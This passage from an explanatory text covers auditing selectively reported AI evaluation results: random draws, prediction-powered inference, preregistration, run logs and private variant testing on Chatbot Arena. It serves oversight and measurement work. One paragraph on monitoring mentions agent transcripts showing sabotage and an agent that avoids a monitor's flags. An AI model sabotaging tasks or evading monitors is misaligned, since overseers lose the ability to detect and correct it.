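The last column is roughly 3 divided by the share. So if n draws turn up nothing unfavourable, the true share is probably below 3/n. Small pools need fewer draws because the judge never draws the same item twice. With three failures among ten results, five draws miss all the failures 8% of the time, compared with 17% in a very large pool with the same share of failures.

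The overseer doesn't have to audit every case. If it makes ten draws in a randomly chosen fifth of cases, a developer who always hides 30% of the evidence has a 19% chance of being caught in any one case and an 88% chance of being caught at least once in ten cases.

A developer can evade random draws by keeping bad results out of the pool, for example by testing on a machine that keeps no records. It could also tamper with the pool if it knew which items the judge would draw. To prevent tampering, the developer should hand over a numbered list of the whole pool before the judge picks any numbers. If the developer can't produce an item that the judge draws, the judge should count it as unfavourable, so that developers don't gain by losing their worst records.

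### Adding a random audit to a selected record

When a developer has already shown its best results, the judge should draw from the rest. In the safety-check example, a developer ran ten checks and showed the best five, all passes, which supports a 55% probability of safety. If the judge then draws two of the five hidden results at random and both are passes, the probability rises to 88%, the same as if five randomly drawn results had all been passes. One pass and one failure lower it to 49%, and two failures lower it to 9%. Two draws are so informative because any failures must be among the five hidden results.

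The same approach works for large records. Suppose a developer logs 1,000 runs and shows 700 of them, all passes. The judge draws 30 of the other 300 and finds 12 passes. The estimated pass rate for the whole pool is

(700 + 300 × 12/30) / 1,000 = 82%

with a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. Thirty draws from the whole pool would have a standard error of about 7 points. The selected record is useful here because the judge knows exactly which part of the pool it covers.

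Sometimes the large record is a cheap score for every item, such as an automated grader's verdict. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, describe a standard way to correct such scores, called *prediction-powered inference*:

estimate = average cheap score over the whole pool + average of (true grade − cheap score) over a random sample

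Suppose an automated grader passes 96% of 10,000 conversations. Experts grade a random 200 of them and pass nine fewer than the automated grader did. The correction is −9/200, or −4.5 points, so the estimate is 91.5%. This removes any consistent bias in the automated scores, but only if the 200 conversations are a random sample. If the developer picked them, the estimate can still be biased.

### Random sampling in AI evaluation

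In a *probability sample*, every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The chances can differ, because an analyst can weight each sampled item by 1 divided by its chance. When the chances are unknown, collecting more data doesn't remove the bias, as in the earlier infection survey.

Kawano and colleagues showed this with conversations that users had rated. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then analysed the data as if the sample were random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

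Some organisations already use random samples. Kawano and colleagues cite a system at Pinterest that uses a daily random sample to estimate how much content breaks its rules. They also note that conversations with deployed AI systems often reach a human reviewer because of a complaint or an automatic flag. To save money, many evaluators score a model on a subset of benchmark questions, chosen using other models' results. Zhang and others, cited in the same paper, report that no such method consistently beats a random subset once the new model is more accurate than the models used to develop the method, as is usually the case when a developer tests its newest model.

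Random draws usually miss important items that are very rare, as in the earlier example of one line of sabotage in a log of a million. Giving suspicious items a higher chance of being drawn can help. Suppose ten transcripts in a million show sabotage, and a monitor flags 10,000, including eight of those ten. A thousand random draws from the full million have a 1% chance of including any sabotage, while a thousand from the flagged transcripts have a 57% chance. However, drawing only from flagged transcripts cannot find the two that the monitor missed, and an agent that knows what the monitor looks for may avoid being flagged at all.

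### Registering the pool in advance

Before running any tests, a developer registers the pool by making a dated record of which tests it will run and which result will count. This record gives the judge the size of the pool, and the judge can then treat a missing result as unfavourable. The judge can also use the p-value of the declared test without adjusting it, because nobody chose that test for its result.

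Medicine has the longest experience with registration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

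In 12 of the 25 later trials, investigators found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If they had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success in nearly half the trials.

A before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of registration, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Ordinary heart care had improved by 2000, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more closely involved in running trials. According to the paper's list, funding for 18 of the 25 later trials also began before 2000, the year the registry opened. Many of these trials were therefore registered before publication but after they had started.

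Some psychology journals publish *registered reports*, for which they review a study's plan and decide whether to publish before anyone knows the results. This limits both p-hacking and publication bias. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference the format caused, since researchers may choose it for hypotheses they are less sure of. Studies preregistered without a journal's advance commitment to publish don't always report fewer positive results than similar unregistered ones.

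### How researchers get around registration

Registration works only if someone compares the plan with the report. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 89 articles that had made this comparison, nearly all in medicine. It estimates that 29% to 37% of studies have a discrepancy in a main outcome and 50% to 75% in a secondary outcome. Some of these changes were legitimate and openly explained, but most of the articles didn't record whether researchers had disclosed the changes, so the rate of undisclosed switching is unknown. In a smaller sample, *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found discrepancies in 45 of 102 comparisons, and the researchers had justified none of them.

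Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, found that 130 of 389 trials had changed a main outcome after registration. Those trials had more favourable results, with effects 16% larger on average than in the others, but the difference shrank to 4% and was no longer significant when the researchers left out trials that compared more than two groups.

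Researchers can also register too late or too vaguely. Of the 559 trials that Chen and colleagues checked, 92 were registered only after the study ended, and 74 were registered without a clear main outcome. An AI developer could register late much more easily than a drug company, because it can run a benchmark privately overnight and register the test the next morning. The registration date is then little evidence that the developer wrote the plan before seeing the results. The overseer can prevent this by keeping the test questions secret until the developer has registered.

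A developer could also register twenty plans and mention only the one that worked, so the judge needs to see every plan the developer has registered.

### Logging every run

A complete log gives the judge the size of the pool and the result of every run, including runs that nobody planned. It is weaker than registration because the developer can still decide afterwards which runs count. Suppose a log lists 30 passes, 4 failures and 6 runs that the developer calls "aborted". The pass rate is 88% without the aborted runs and 75% if they count as failures. The judge should report both figures unless the log shows that the runs stopped for reasons unrelated to their results.

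Logs of AI agents can be detailed enough to show whether the reported numbers match what the code produced. Bertran and colleagues used full transcripts to check this, and they recommend that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis also publish the prompts and the spread of results from many runs. A record of prompts would also show whether someone tried several and selected among them, which replay can't detect.

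The obvious way for a developer to evade a log is to leave runs out of it. An overseer can compare the log with bills for computing time, but this won't reveal a small trial run. A developer could try fifty configurations on a few test questions each without logging them, then make one official run with the most promising.

### Disclosing how many items were tried

If the developer won't share a log, it can at least state how many runs it made so that the judge can apply the best-of-k correction. But even an honest developer may undercount, perhaps by leaving out runs it regarded as practice. If it made 100 runs but counts only the 10 it considers serious, the judge subtracts 1.54 standard deviations instead of 2.51, and the corrected estimate is still almost one standard deviation too high.

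An overseer that can't require even a count may still be able to control the format, for instance by making exposure expire if a party doesn't use it.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for language models. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 50-point lead over another should win about 57% of their contests.

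In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some developers tested many private variants of a model and could publish only the best score. They collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They identified 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A separate leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43.

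In their simulation, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points more than a single variant did on average. In their small test on the real leaderboard, two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would fade as new votes came in. It also noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, and said any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the paper's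 authors work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

The two estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. If all the variants are identical, their scores differ only by luck in the voting. By Singh and colleagues' formula, the standard deviation of that luck is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. They calculate that picking the best of 50 variants would then add 17.7 points, but their approximation overestimates the gain. The exact figure is about 14, not far from the operators' 11.

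If the variants really differ, the gain is larger, but most of it is real. For example, if their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 50 will score about 47 points above the average variant. About 4 of those points are luck, and the other 43 reflect Arena voters' actual preference for that variant. LMArena is therefore right that new votes on the released model remove the luck, and that helping developers find their best variant can be useful.

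New votes don't remove the other 43 points, which can mislead anyone who reads the score as a measure of general ability, because a variant may win by suiting the voters' tastes. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the operators' statement that Meta should have made it clearer that one Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". He also objects that the operators, in their first reply to the paper, ignored the unpublished scores of withdrawn variants, which would help people judge how well a developer's models do overall.

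Arena's current policy, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated in April 2026), addresses luck but not selection among different variants. A score from private testing stays "preliminary" until the public model has collected enough new votes, and nobody can stop the test of a public model once it starts. But developers may still test several private variants and withdraw them after seeing the results, and the policy doesn't require anyone to publish how many were tested.

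Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. With three identical variants, the gain from luck would be about 5 points instead of 14. Developers can easily evade a limit on simultaneous tests by testing one batch after another, so publishing every score matters more.
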